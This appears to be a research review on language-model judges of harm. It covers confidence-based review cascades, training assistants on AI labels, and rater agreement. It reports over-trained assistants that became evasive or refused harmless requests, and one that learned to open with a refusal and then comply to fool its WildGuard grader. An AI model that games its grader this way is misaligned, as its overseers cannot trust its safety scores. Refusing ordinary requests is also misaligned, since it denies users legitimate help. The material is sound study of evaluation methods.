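The test used pairs of summaries and aimed for 90% agreement with people. Mistral-7B judged each pair first and passed it to GPT-3.5 if its confidence was too low, and GPT-3.5 could pass it on to GPT-4. This system judged 55.7% of the pairs and met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 random splits of the data. Accepting GPT-4's verdicts whenever its confidence was at least 90% covered 89.6% of the pairs but met the target in only 42.0% of the splits. The guarantee applies only to new items that resemble the labelled sample, which seriously limits its use in a filter when users keep finding new ways to disguise harmful requests.

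A confidence threshold helps little if a judge is as confident in its wrong verdicts as in its right ones. Hu calculated each model's error rate on the half of the texts where it was most confident, as if people had reviewed the rest. Qwen2.5-32B's error rate fell from 13.6% on all the texts to 4.4% on that half, and Gemma's fell from 17.3% to 8.4%. OLMo's fell only from 32.2% to 24.7%, even though OLMo had one of the lowest ECEs. Adjusting the temperature wouldn't change these figures, because it doesn't change how the verdicts rank by confidence.

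Pal (2026), in *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, raises further doubts about using confidence to choose cases for review. A single classifier judged replies from 12 models, and one person checked about 80 replies from each model. The classifier's average confidence on a model's replies correlated only weakly with its agreement with the person (0.31, not statistically significant).

Pal concludes that confidence is a poor guide to human agreement, but the evidence is too weak to support so firm a conclusion. With only 12 data points, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.32 to 0.75. The comparison also uses averages for each model's replies, while a review system has to pick out individual replies. A more direct test would check whether the classifier was less confident about the replies on which the person disagreed with it.

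A low probability doesn't show why a judge is uncertain, so Bachar and colleagues let their judges answer either that the evidence was inconclusive, for example because part of a video transcript was missing, or that the policy didn't clearly cover the case. They propose sending cases with inconclusive evidence to senior reviewers and using cases of unclear policy to improve the policy, since a reviewer working from the same unclear rules may be no more certain than the judge.

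## Training assistants on a model's judgements of harm

The training standard tests a judge indirectly, by comparing an assistant trained on the judge's labels with one trained on human labels. The result also depends on the starting model, the replies the judge compared and the people who rate the finished assistant.

### The first comparison with human labels

Bai and colleagues trained an assistant without any human labels about harm:

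1. They collected 42,496 prompts in which people tried to provoke a model into harmful replies, and had a model write another 140,335.
2. An assistant trained only to be helpful answered these prompts and revised its own answers. Bai and colleagues fine-tuned a base model on the revisions.
3. The fine-tuned model wrote two new replies to each of the 182,831 prompts, and a feedback model chose the less harmful one.
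4. They mixed these choices with 135,296 human choices about helpfulness and trained a preference model on both.
5. Reinforcement learning then trained the fine-tuned model to earn high scores from the preference model.

Crowdworkers talked to the finished assistants and chose between replies from two of them at each turn. Bai and colleagues converted about 8,000 choices about harmlessness into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. An assistant that leads another by d points should win 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) of their comparisons, or 64% for a 100-point lead. The assistants trained on model-made labels scored significantly higher on harmlessness than those trained on human labels.

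This result partly reflects a change in the crowdworkers' instructions. Bai and colleagues told them to prefer a reply that explained its objection over an evasive one when both were equally harmless. The RLHF assistant had been trained on older choices that probably rewarded evasiveness, so it faced a different standard in the test. Its harmlessness score fell late in training, probably because it was becoming more evasive.

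With model-made labels, a developer who changes the definition of a good reply can rewrite the principles and relabel all the pairs without hiring anyone. This advantage doesn't show that the feedback model was better than people at recognising harm.

The assistants also started from different models, since the RLHF assistant began as a base model that had not been trained on the revisions. The revisions alone can't explain the result, because the model fine-tuned on them was more harmful than the RLHF assistant until it went through reinforcement learning.

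### A cleaner comparison at Google

Lee and colleagues trained both assistants from the same starting model and changed only the source of the labels. PaLM 2 L, the largest judge, supplied the AI labels, and the assistants and preference models were all the much smaller PaLM 2 XS. People rated 64% of the starting model's replies harmless, and training raised this to 76% with human labels and 88% with AI labels. After adjusting for reply length, the figures were 78% with human labels and 91% with AI labels.

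Evasiveness is a less likely explanation this time, because a rater asked only whether a reply is harmful has no reason to mark down an evasive one. The judge had agreed with only 72.1% of the human choices, but some of the human labels were probably wrong too, so the judge may have been right in some of the disagreements.

Lee and colleagues compared judges of different sizes only on summarization. They also trained a summarizer on labels from the smallest judge.

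| Judge | Agreement with human choices | Chose the same position after a swap | People preferred the trained summarizer to the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 L | 78.0% | 18% | 71% |
| PaLM 2 S | 73.8% | 21% | not tested |
| PaLM 2 XS | 62.7% | 56% | 68% |

The smallest judge's agreement was 15 points lower, but the summarizer trained on its labels did only three points worse, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Position bias may explain why. The smallest judge often chose whichever summary came second, and averaging its answers over both orders moves the labels for those pairs towards 50%. The preference model learns little from such labels, so they do less harm than wrong ones would. If they were right half the time, the smallest judge must have been right on about 79% of the other pairs.

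How a developer uses a judge may matter as much as the judge's size. When the smallest judge scored summaries directly during reinforcement learning, with no preference model in between, people preferred the trained model's summaries to the starting model's 74% of the time. Lee and colleagues think direct scoring helped partly because a preference model goes out of date as the assistant's replies change.

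Another experiment by Lee and colleagues suggests that small improvements in the labels matter a lot. A better prompt raised a judge's agreement from 76.1% to 78.0%, and people preferred the resulting summarizer 59% of the time. But the preference model trained on the better labels was less accurate (74.2% versus 77.9%). Lee and colleagues caution that the experiment compared only two summarizers.

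### Labels that were worse than chance

Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023), in *RLCD*, tried Anthropic's method with much smaller feedback models and got far worse labels. They used Meta's 7B and 30B LLaMA base models to write and label the pairs, with the same 16 principles. The preference model and the assistant were always 7B. They tested each preference model on 2,000 pairs labelled by people.

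| Labels used for training | 7B | 30B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, no worked examples | 35.6% | 45.7% |
| Harmlessness, with worked examples | 40.6% | 57.0% |
| Helpfulness, no worked examples | 60.6% | 66.2% |

The margin of error is about two points, so three of the four harmlessness scores are clearly below the 50% expected from guessing. The 7B labels must have contained some information about harm, because reversing the preference model's choices would have made it right 64.4% of the time.

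Yang and colleagues offer several explanations. Some of the principles also ask for helpfulness, which can favour the more harmful reply. A small model may also respond to the word "harmful" by choosing the more harmful reply, even when the question asks for the less harmful one. They note that Anthropic's feedback models also seemed to need worked examples and well over 10B parameters to beat chance. The human labels may also contain errors.

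Errors in the human labels probably aren't the main problem, because PaLM 2 L agreed with 69.4% of the human choices from the same Anthropic dataset when given no worked examples. That model was instruction-trained as well as larger, so size may not explain the whole difference.

Yang and colleagues' own method, RLCD, needs no judge. They ask the model for one harmless reply and one harmful reply, then label the harmless one as better. Preference models trained on these labels agreed with people 52.4% of the time at 7B and 55.9% at 30B. People also rated the resulting assistants as more harmless than those trained on the judge's labels, using a scale on which the two scores add up to nine. The average scores were 5.62 and 3.38 at 7B, and the gap narrowed to 4.71 and 4.29 at 30B.

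To isolate the effect of the judge's labels, Yang and colleagues had the judge relabel the RLCD pairs. GPT-4 then compared the harmlessness of assistants trained on the original and new labels. It preferred the assistant trained on the original labels 86.0% of the time when the 7B model did the relabelling, and 54.6% of the time when the 30B model did. The pairs were good enough to train on, but the 7B judge's labels made the assistant much less harmless, while the 30B judge's labels made it only slightly less so.

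### Random mistakes and systematic ones

Training can tolerate many wrong labels if the mistakes are random. Suppose people prefer reply A to reply B with probability p, and the judge's label follows their preference except that it flips at random with probability q. The share of labels that favour A is then

p′ = (1 − q)p + q(1 − p).

If p is 0.9 and the flip rate q is 0.3, p′ is 0.66. The preference model still learns that A is better, but the ideal gap between the two scores shrinks from 2.2 to 0.7. More labels make the estimate of 0.66 more precise, and A keeps the higher score as long as fewer than half the labels flip.

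More labels don't help if the judge is consistently wrong about a recognisable kind of reply. The preference model learns the wrong rule more strongly, and reinforcement learning then rewards the assistant for following it. The 7B LLaMA labels seem to have had this problem, since random mistakes wouldn't push agreement so far below 50%.

Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, directly tested how a grader's mistakes affect the models trained on its judgements, though they used factual questions rather than judgements of harm. They trained 7B and 8B models to answer or say "I don't know". One grader rewarded about 35% of wrong answers, in an arbitrary pattern that the models couldn't learn. After training, the grader accepted 83% to 85% of the models' wrong answers to the training questions, but only 35% to 36% on new questions, which is no more than chance. The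 models had memorised individual answers without learning a general rule.

Mistakes about a whole category spread much further. The 750 training questions included twelve about capitals of former states, such as the Ottoman Empire, that an 8B Llama model answered correctly. With one grader, changing the verdicts on those twelve answers from "accept" to "reject" raised the model's refusal rate on unseen former-state capitals from 5% to 90%, even though the model could name all of these capitals before training. A majority vote of five judges didn't solve the problem, because the judges had the same doubts.

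Harm labels could cause the same problem. If a judge wrongly rejects a few harmless replies about medicines, for example, the assistant might learn to refuse most questions about them. Yue and Vance found that overall accuracy and refusal rates didn't reveal the lost category, so a developer would need to check refusals by topic.

### Training too hard against the judge

Even a good preference model can produce a bad assistant if training goes on for too long. Bai and colleagues found that over-trained assistants became too harsh or added stock phrases to most replies to provocative prompts. One assistant answered a question about white superiority by condemning racism, then told the user "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are." Presumably, the preference model had learned that good replies often include reassurance, so the assistant could easily raise its score by adding it everywhere.

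Bai and colleagues reduced the problem by rewriting some principles to discourage overreaction, using many principles and clamping the probabilities in the labels. Another common safeguard is to penalise the assistant for moving too far from its starting point. Lee and colleagues trained theirs to maximise

(1 − β) × reward − β × KL,

where KL measures how far the assistant's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. They set β, the weight of the penalty, at 0.05.

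Yang and colleagues saw extreme over-training in the assistant trained on labels from the 30B judge with worked examples. Its preference model was the only judge-labelled one to beat chance on harmlessness, but the assistant ended up giving vague, useless replies. When a user mentioned having just flown from Los Angeles to Atlanta, it apologised and said it wasn't sure how to help. An assistant like this would do well on a test that looked only for harmful replies. Yang and colleagues suspect that the worked examples focused too heavily on harmlessness.

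Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) report a more recent case at KT, a Korean telecoms company, in *Jev-as-a-Reward*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on probabilities from Jev, a commercial judge. For harmful requests, the reward was 1 − p, where p is the probability that the reply helps cause harm. For other requests, they penalised refusals, and one version also rewarded helpfulness.

With that version, Llama's rate of harmful replies to HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, fell from 28.7% to 1.7% in one run and to 3.3% in another. The judge cost about $2 per run in a version without the helpfulness reward. But in one of the Qwen runs, the refusal rate for harmless requests that look risky rose from 17.9% to 70.2%.

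Converting Jev's probabilities to 0 or 1 made training less effective. The training method compares eight replies to the same prompt, so the model learns nothing from a prompt if all eight get the same reward. This happened for 92% of harmful Llama prompts with binary rewards, compared with 70% to 75% with probabilities. With binary rewards, the attack success rate on HarmBench fell only to about 16%, and harmful replies that Jev confidently passed became more common, according to a guard model used to check the results.

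The open WildGuard classifier looked like a good substitute for Jev on HarmBench, where attack success fell to 4.0% and 6.3%. But in one run, harmful replies that WildGuard confidently passed rose from 0.95% to 2.01% of all replies to harmful prompts, according to a second judge. Most of the replies behind this rise began with a refusal and then gave the user what they had asked for. WildGuard apparently gave too much weight to the opening refusal, and the assistant learned to exploit this.

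Most of these measurements came from models, and the measurements may understate the remaining harm. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), a study of assistants trained on simulated user feedback, the judge used for evaluation rated replies as less harmful than people did in two of the three settings.

### How large the judge needs to be

Yang and colleagues' relabelling experiment comes closest to testing how a judge's size affects harmlessness training. It suggests that a 7B judge was too small and a 30B judge was almost large enough, but it used 2023 base models without worked examples. WildGuard also has 7B parameters, but its training as a safety classifier made it far more useful, even though the assistant learned to exploit it.

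A better comparison of grader sizes comes from outside safety. *RANGER* (2026) trained an agent to search a graph of connected information, using graders of 8B, 24B and 128B. The agent trained with the 8B grader did much worse than the one trained with the 24B grader, and also worse than an existing method. Moving from 24B to 128B helped only slightly. The 8B grader was the most generous with rewards, which may have given the agent more grading mistakes to exploit.

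Better training methods can partly make up for a smaller judge. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a 0.5B model trained on maths problems did as well with a 1.5B judge as with a 4B one when training included a penalty designed to stop it exploiting the judge. Training also took 84 minutes instead of 88. Maths answers are much easier to check than harm, so the method may not make up for a smaller judge as well in safety training.

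A stronger judge may help mainly by avoiding systematic mistakes. Yue and Vance also used Claude Sonnet 5.5 as a grader, and its greater knowledge corrected only about one more answer per hundred new questions. But models trained with it didn't refuse any questions about capitals of former states that they had known before training, while models trained with most of the strict smaller judges refused more than half.

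Even the largest judges may not catch the harmful replies that remain after training. Lee, Moon and colleagues had two people label 200 replies from late in training. Ten of the replies that Jev had confidently passed were harmful according to the final human labels. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 caught only one of them. But the two people often disagreed (kappa 0.21), and none of the ten was labelled harmful by both. Some of the apparent misses may therefore be disagreements about what counts as harm, which a larger judge wouldn't resolve.

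## Agreement with human raters

The two people who checked Jev's verdicts often disagreed with each other, which is common when people rate harm. So a judge's agreement with people means little unless we also know how well people agree with each other on the same texts.

### How much people disagree

In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) studied 1,000 conversations in which crowdworkers had tried to provoke Anthropic's 52B assistants into bad behaviour. The crowdworker and three reviewers each rated the attempt's success from 0 to 4. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss's kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters), was 0.32. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers turned the ratings into yes-or-no verdicts, and to 0.55 when they also left out the crowdworker's ratings.

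Agreement can be even lower. The *DICES Dataset* (2023) holds over 2.5 million safety ratings of 1,340 chatbot conversations. Omar and colleagues found an alpha of only 0.20 among the raters of its 350-conversation subset. *DisaBench* (2026), a study of harms to disabled people, reports an average kappa of 0.31 on whether a response was harmful. Its raters agreed most about physical harm and stereotyping, and hardly at all about pity (0.09).

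Other studies report almost perfect agreement. In *Code Red! On the Harmfulness of Applying Off-the-shelf Large Language Models* (2025), three of the authors rated the harmfulness of 1,000 responses to programming requests and reached an alpha of 0.95. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), two evaluators disagreed about the harmfulness of only 32 of 720 English responses.

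Preparation probably explains part of this difference. The three *Code Red!* raters first discussed the labels, expanded the definitions and chose examples, while Ganguli and colleagues deliberately left "harmful" undefined for their crowdworkers. Raters who have agreed on a rule will apply it consistently, but other people may still reject the rule. A judge that agreed with people as well as Ganguli's reviewers agreed with each other would fall well short of the agreement among the *Code Red!* raters.

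Agreement also depends on which model wrote the replies. In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025), alpha was 0.818 for replies from GPT-4o and 0.534 for those from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports a similar pattern and attributes it to ambiguous replies rather than to careless raters.

However, alpha also falls when a model's replies are all about equally harmful, because there is little variation for raters to agree on. In *Alignment Drift*, most disagreements about the Claude models and GPT-5 were between ratings only one step apart on the scale. Gwet's AC2, an agreement measure that is less sensitive to lopsided ratings, stayed high. The raters may therefore have judged these replies similarly.

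### Mistakes and differences of value

Some disagreements are simple mistakes. The *Code Red!* raters sometimes missed a short warning inside a long reply, and rereading the reply would settle most of these cases.

A second look won't settle a disagreement that comes from values rather than carelessness. Collecting many ratings of the same text can help distinguish the two. Random mistakes mostly cancel out in a large group's average, so carelessness is unlikely to explain a persistent difference between the averages of two large groups. DICES allows this comparison because it records raters' location, ethnicity, age group and gender. Group differences also affect the results for language-model judges. Three of the four that passed Omar and colleagues' test overall failed it among Latinx raters.

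Raters can also differ in strictness. The four *DisaBench* raters gave prompts median harm ratings ranging from 2 to 4, yet ranked the categories of harm almost identically. Each also gave the highest ratings to harms connected with their own disability. This could reflect different values, but personal experience may also help someone recognise a harm that others miss.

Sometimes a judge and the human raters have answered different questions. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, used GPT-4o-mini to check PKU-SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset. The model classified 82.2% of the preferred responses as unsafe. The raters had only picked the safer of two responses, and both could be unsafe, so GPT-4o-mini's verdicts don't necessarily contradict the raters' choices.

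Majority labels hide disagreements that come from differences in people's values. Suppose 60% of people find a certain kind of joke harmful and 40% don't. A model that always calls such jokes harmful will match the majority of a very large panel every time, while a randomly chosen person will match it only 60% of the time. The model scores higher only because it always gives the more common opinion, which doesn't make it a better judge of harm.

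### The ceiling on agreement

Suppose each reply has a correct label, and three independent raters are each right 80% of the time. Their majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

A fourth rater of the same quality agrees with the majority when both are right or both are wrong:

0.8 × 0.896 + 0.2 × 0.104 = 0.738

A perfect judge would score only 89.6% against these labels, because it would disagree with the majority of raters whenever they were wrong. A judge that scores 85% would be right about 94% of the time if its mistakes were independent of the raters'.

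A judge needs to agree with the majority vote of a three-rater panel only 73.8% of the time to be as accurate as a single rater. Such a judge would be wrong 20% of the time, compared with 10.4% for the majority vote, so it could replace one rater but not the whole panel. A judge as accurate as the panel would agree with the majority vote 81.4% of the time.

Comparing a model's agreement with the majority to a human rater's is unfair if the rater's own vote counts towards that majority. Each of the three original raters agrees with their joint majority 84% of the time, about ten percentage points more than an equally good outside rater would. Calderon and colleagues' test avoids this problem by leaving out one rater at a time.

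The same model can be used to make a rough estimate of rater accuracy from kappa. If half the texts are harmful and each rater is right with probability a, the kappa between two raters is (2a − 1)². Raters who are right 80% of the time would have a kappa of only 0.36. The kappa of 0.55 among Ganguli's reviewers would correspond to each being right about 87% of the time.

Raters' mistakes often aren't independent, because some replies mislead almost everyone. Suppose every rater misjudges the same 10% of replies and is right on eight-ninths of the rest. Each rater is still right 80% of the time, but agreement with the majority changes.

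| Who is compared with the majority of three | Independent mistakes | 10% of replies fool every rater |
|---|---|---|
| A fourth rater, right 80% of the time | 73.8% | 87.6% |
| A perfect judge | 89.6% | 86.9% |
| A judge wrong only on the replies that fool every rater | n/a | 96.9% |

When the raters share mistakes, the fourth rater agrees with the majority slightly more often than a perfect judge does. A judge that copies these mistakes scores ten points higher than the perfect judge. High agreement with people can therefore partly reflect shared mistakes, especially if the judge learned from similar human labels.

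### Judges and people on the same texts

Testing the rater standard requires labels from a judge and at least two people on the same texts. *Chain of Risk*, from May 2026, has these for 80 texts, a mix of models' written reasoning and final responses. Three people and two judges, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini Flash 3, scored each text from 1 to 5 on 20 safety principles. A score of 4 or 5 counted as unsafe.

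| Measure | Between people | Between judges and people | Between the two judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning: kappa, safe or unsafe | 0.623 | 0.708 | 0.717 |
| Responses: kappa, safe or unsafe | 0.683 | 0.741 | 0.748 |
| Reasoning: exact same score | 80.9% | 84.7% | 85.1% |
| Responses: exact same score | 84.3% | 86.7% | 85.6% |

The model judges agreed with people slightly more than people agreed with each other. The models also agreed with each other about as much as they agreed with people, so there is little sign of mistakes that only models make.

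The sample is only 80 texts, though. Each text was scored 20 times, giving 1,600 sets of scores, but scores of the same text are far from independent, so a kappa gap of 0.06 on the responses could easily be due to chance.

Using 20 principles also raises agreement. If 15 of them don't apply to a text about poison, everyone will give that text a 1 on all 15, and exact agreement will be at least 75% before anyone has made a difficult judgement. Kappa also rises when raters recognise that a poison recipe has nothing to do with copyright. This raises the agreement figures for both human raters and model judges, but it could hide a gap between them on the principles that do apply.

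The researchers also balanced the 80 texts across types of failure, which they defined using the judges' own scores. A text counted as unsafe only if the two judges' average score on some principle was at least 4, so the sample may contain few unsafe texts that one of the judges missed completely.

*Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* reports a higher kappa of 0.86 between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a person who labelled 185 responses. Only one person labelled them, so it is unclear whether a second person would have agreed with the first more than the judge did. Biskupski and Kleber's comparison of 37 judges has the same limitation.

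The researchers also included extra unsafe responses among the 185. The kappa of 0.67 between Claude and GPT-4o came from a sample in which only about 8% of responses were unsafe, so the mix of responses may explain part of the difference.

### What a balanced sample hides

Kumar and colleagues compared four judges with human labels on 200 responses. Two authors labelled the responses without seeing the judges' verdicts, then settled their disagreements.

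| Judge | Verdicts matching the final human labels, out of 200 | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 186 | 93.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 182 | 91.0% |
| Llama Guard 2, 8B | 169 | 84.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 164 | 82.0% |

Kumar and colleagues don't report how often the two authors agreed at first, so it's unclear whether any judge matched a single rater. Claude Sonnet 5 came last although it is newer than Haiku 4.5. It may have applied a different standard of harm, but Kumar and colleagues don't report which kinds of mistake it made.

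Half of the 200 responses were ones that GPT-4o-mini had called unsafe, and half were ones it had called safe. The authors disagreed with one of the "unsafe" verdicts and 13 of the "safe" ones. Most safety tests contain far more safe verdicts than this. Suppose GPT-4o-mini flags 10% of responses, as it did for one of the trained models on one benchmark, and its verdicts are wrong as often as in the sample. Out of 1,000 responses, we would expect:

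| | People: harmful | People: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: harmful | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Judge: harmless | 117 | 783 | 900 |
| Total | 216 | 784 | 1,000 |

Agreement falls only from 93% to 88%, but recall falls from 88% to 46% and kappa from 0.86 to 0.57. The judge labels 10% of responses harmful, whereas human raters would label about 22% harmful. The human figure is estimated from only 13 mistakes in 100 verdicts, so it could plausibly be from 17% to 29%.

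This example may make the judge look too weak, because some of the 200 responses came from models with their safety training removed. A safer model would probably produce fewer harmful responses for the judge to miss, so fewer than 13% of the judge's "safe" verdicts on that model might be wrong.

Kumar and colleagues conclude that their harm rates are mild underestimates and that their new training method is, if anything, more effective than measured. The claim about the training method holds if the judge misses a fixed share of harmful responses, because it then misses more of them in the worse model. But if 13% of "safe" verdicts are wrong for both models, a measured gap of ten points means a true gap of 8.6. Separate human labels for each model would show which assumption is more accurate.

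Leaving out unclear cases also makes a judge look more accurate than it is. Suppose a judge is right on 98% of clear cases and 70% of unclear ones. It would score 98% on a set like Bai and colleagues' 254 conversations, which leaves out the unclear ones. If half of real cases are unclear, its accuracy on real cases would be 84%.

### Violence, advice and expert knowledge

Judges seem to agree much more about violence than about financial advice. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, asked six judges whether GPT-4o-mini's responses were safe. Alpha, a measure of agreement, was 0.60 on 56 English responses to questions about violence, crime and similar subjects, and −0.04 on 300 responses that gave advice in regulated fields such as finance or made automated decisions about people.

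The study has no human labels, so it can't show which judges were right. But when two judges give opposite yes-or-no verdicts, one of them must disagree with any label a person would have given. Pairs of judges disagreed on 26.2% of the advice verdicts on average, so the average judge would differ from any set of human labels at least 13.1% of the time. For violence, the minimum is 4.0%.

One judge may account for most of the disagreement about advice. Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of these responses unsafe, on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give advice in regulated fields. If it flagged 80% of them and the other five judges flagged none, pairs of judges would disagree on 26.7% of verdicts on average, almost exactly the observed figure. Haiku seems to have applied a stricter policy rather than misunderstood the advice. Vishnubhotla and colleagues conclude that models are poor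 at identifying unsafe advice, but that is hard to establish without human labels.

They did find a more specific weakness when they read some of Gemini 2.5 Flash's verdicts. The model was better at recognising appropriate content than at noticing omissions. For example, GPT-4o-mini sometimes predicted a person's credit score in a single sentence with no warning or disclaimer, and Gemini did not flag this even though its instructions covered warnings. In financial or medical advice, a missing warning can be the main problem.

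Judging some harms also requires knowledge that most raters lack. Ganguli and colleagues weren't sure whether their crowdworkers could evaluate instructions for building a bomb or making methamphetamine. Someone without training in chemistry can see that a reply contains instructions but may not know whether they would work. Raters could easily make the same mistakes as each other, and a judge that knew more chemistry would then score lower for giving correct verdicts.

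Ganguli and colleagues suggest bringing in specialist organisations and letting crowdworkers flag cases that need an expert. The comparisons with experts described earlier are less encouraging than those with ordinary raters. In *MHSafeEval*, kappa with two experts was below 0.4, and Keeman and Keeman's psychologist rated Gemini's handling of crises much more harshly than Gemini did as the judge. Both studies were about mental health, so they give little evidence about judging chemistry or weapons.

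### Languages other than English

Government bodies from eight countries and the European Union compared a language model judge with human annotators in ten languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports how often the two disagreed about whether a reply was acceptable. Acceptability covered relevance as well as safety.

| Language | Judge and people disagreed |
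|---|---|
| English, Cantonese, Malay, Kiswahili | 5% or less |
| Korean | 6.7% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| Mandarin Chinese | 10.6% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Japanese | 18.9% |

Japanese had the most disagreement and Kiswahili some of the least, which is surprising because models usually have far more Japanese training data. The annotation may explain this, since different institutes annotated different languages, mostly with few annotators. An unusually strict annotator would make the judge look worse in that language. The Cantonese test also left out jailbreaks, which caused the most disagreement in the other non-English languages.

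The judge and the annotators disagreed most often about replies that began with a warning and then gave harmful help, which the judge often accepted. In one example, a user asked whether they could run a DNA test on a named person's lock of hair. The reply explained what the test would need and recommended legal advice. The judge accepted it because it was factual and included a warning, while the annotator thought its tone and detail encouraged the test. Reasonable people could disagree about this reply, so not every mismatch is a mistake by the judge. Annotators also sometimes changed their verdicts when they saw the same prompt again.

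Other studies give mixed results. In *Single Canonical Prompts*, kappa between the judge and the annotator was 0.92 in English, 0.82 in Chinese and 0.81 in text that mixed the two. The paper describes this agreement as stable, but the Chinese and mixed-language groups had only 55 responses each, so the margin of error is roughly 0.15, too wide to rule out a real drop. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues machine-translated the responses about violence, alpha between judges fell from 0.60 in English to 0.48 in Hindi and 0.42 in Telugu.

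Human agreement varies between languages too. For *RedVox* (2026), two native speakers per language rated 250 outputs from speech models in five languages. Their agreement on yes-or-no safety verdicts, measured with Gwet's AC1, ranged from 0.69 in Spanish to 0.96 in French. A judge would therefore need a much lower score in Spanish than in French to agree with the raters as well as they agree with each other. Each language had a different pair of raters, so the gap may reflect the raters more than the language.

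### How evaluators check their judges

Vij and colleagues used the human verdict whenever it differed from the judge's. This protects the results from the judge's mistakes, but it requires people to read the replies, which removes most of the savings from automated judging. They recommend finding ways to flag borderline cases automatically and send only those to people.

The government bodies used two judges in their next joint exercise, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), which tested AI agents in nine languages. Human annotators again checked the verdicts. A second judge can reveal doubtful cases but not mistakes that both judges make.

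Yang and colleagues used several models to label 37,660 Chinese replies, which were too many for three experts to read. The experts then checked selected subsets without seeing the models' labels. A judge's score on this dataset therefore partly measures its agreement with other models. The researchers also added a "disputed" label for cases without a stable yes-or-no answer, so that some differences of opinion do not count as mistakes.

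When harm is rare, evaluators need to check many "safe" verdicts. If people read a random sample of 200 and find no harmful replies, up to about 1.5% of all the replies judged "safe" could still be harmful. A judge that flags only 1% of replies could then be missing more than half of the harmful ones. Having at least two people label each reply independently would also show how much agreement to expect.

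### Where judges have matched a single rater

Language model judges have met some version of the rater standard on three tasks. In *Chain of Risk*, two commercial models of unpublished size met it when scoring replies and reasoning against detailed written principles. The sample was small and balanced, so this is weak evidence of how well the models would judge in ordinary use.

On DICES-350, the 12B Gemma 3 model passed Omar and colleagues' test overall and within every demographic group. The test was fairly easy to pass because the human raters agreed so little on these conversations.

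Qwen3-8B is the smallest model that seems to have matched a human rater, in judging abuse in conversations with AI systems. Replacing a person with this model lowered agreement by 0.02, within the fall of about 0.03 that Omar and colleagues' rule would allow. This result is stronger than the one on DICES because people agreed with each other far more about abuse. But 8B isn't a general threshold, since Llama-3.1-8B and the larger Qwen3-14B both lowered agreement by more than the rule allows, and no model of any size passed on the hate-speech dataset.

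## Tests with altered wording, rules and outputs

Most of the agreement figures so far come from ordinary replies judged under a fixed set of instructions. A judge can do well on these by relying on clues that usually accompany a harmless reply, such as an apology, but fail when a clue is misleading. Researchers test for this by changing something that shouldn't affect the verdict and counting how many verdicts change. They also give judges replies from a new source, such as a different model, and check whether the judges are still as accurate.

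Counting how often a judge's verdicts flip requires no human labels. If a judge gives different verdicts on two equally harmful versions of a reply, one verdict must be wrong. But verdicts can also differ when the same input is run twice, so researchers need to measure that variation and subtract it. If 8% of verdicts flip after a change and 5% flip on a rerun, the change accounts for only about three percentage points. A low flip rate doesn't establish that a judge is accurate, since a judge that calls every reply safe never flips.

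### Apologies and the order of replies

In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) tested 11 judges from five model families, including at least one larger and one smaller model from each. They used 2,303 pairs of replies that trained annotators had compared for safety. Three annotators labelled each pair in most categories, but the 1,152 pairs about child sexual abuse material had two expert labels each.

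The researchers added superficial features to the replies, such as an apology, a fake source or a closing offer of help. In the copy test, the judge compared a reply with an altered copy of itself, so the right answer was always a tie. The score was the altered copy's share of wins minus the original's. In the win-rate test, the judge compared replies from two models, and the researchers measured how much one model's win rate changed when they altered all its replies. They also swapped the order of the replies in both tests.

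In the table, positive numbers mean that the judge favoured the apology or the reply shown first, negative numbers mean the opposite, and zero is ideal.

| Judge | Agreement with people | Apology, copy test | Apology, win-rate test | Order, copy test | Order, win-rate test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 71% | 66 | 6 | 9 | 18 |
| Llama 3 8B | 66% | 48 | 12 | 64 | 4 |
| Command R Plus | 62% | −2 | 1 | 0 | 13 |
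| Command R | 62% | −49 | −8 | −36 | 0 |
| Mistral Large | 68% | 39 | 1 | 0 | −12 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 65% | 40 | 5 | 1 | −1 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 70% | 46 | 4 | −1 | −16 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 66% | 67 | 10 | −11 | −29 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 67% | 97 | 15 | 5 | −4 |
| GPT-4o | 68% | 83 | 13 | 0 | −15 |
| GPT-4o mini | 69% | 76 | 12 | 1 | −23 |

GPT-4 Turbo almost always judged a reply safer if it began with an apology, even when the two replies were otherwise identical. This test exaggerates the practical problem, because a very slight preference can decide between otherwise identical replies. When the replies came from different models, the apology changed GPT-4 Turbo's results by 15 points, which is enough to change which of two similar models looks safer. By comparison, reruns changed win rates by less than one point.

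Larger models were not consistently more robust. In the win-rate test, an apology swayed the larger judge less in every family except GPT-4, or four of the five. The larger Llama, Command and Mistral judges were more sensitive to order than the smaller models in their families, while Claude 3 Sonnet and both larger GPT-4 models were less sensitive. Averaging the two orders, as described earlier, removes much of the order bias but does not reduce the effect of apologies.

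Agreement with human raters did not reliably predict robustness. Command R Plus tied for the lowest agreement but was the least affected by apologies. Some of its disagreements may not have been mistakes about safety, though, because the researchers encouraged annotators to choose the better-quality reply when both were equally safe, but prompted the judges to call a tie.

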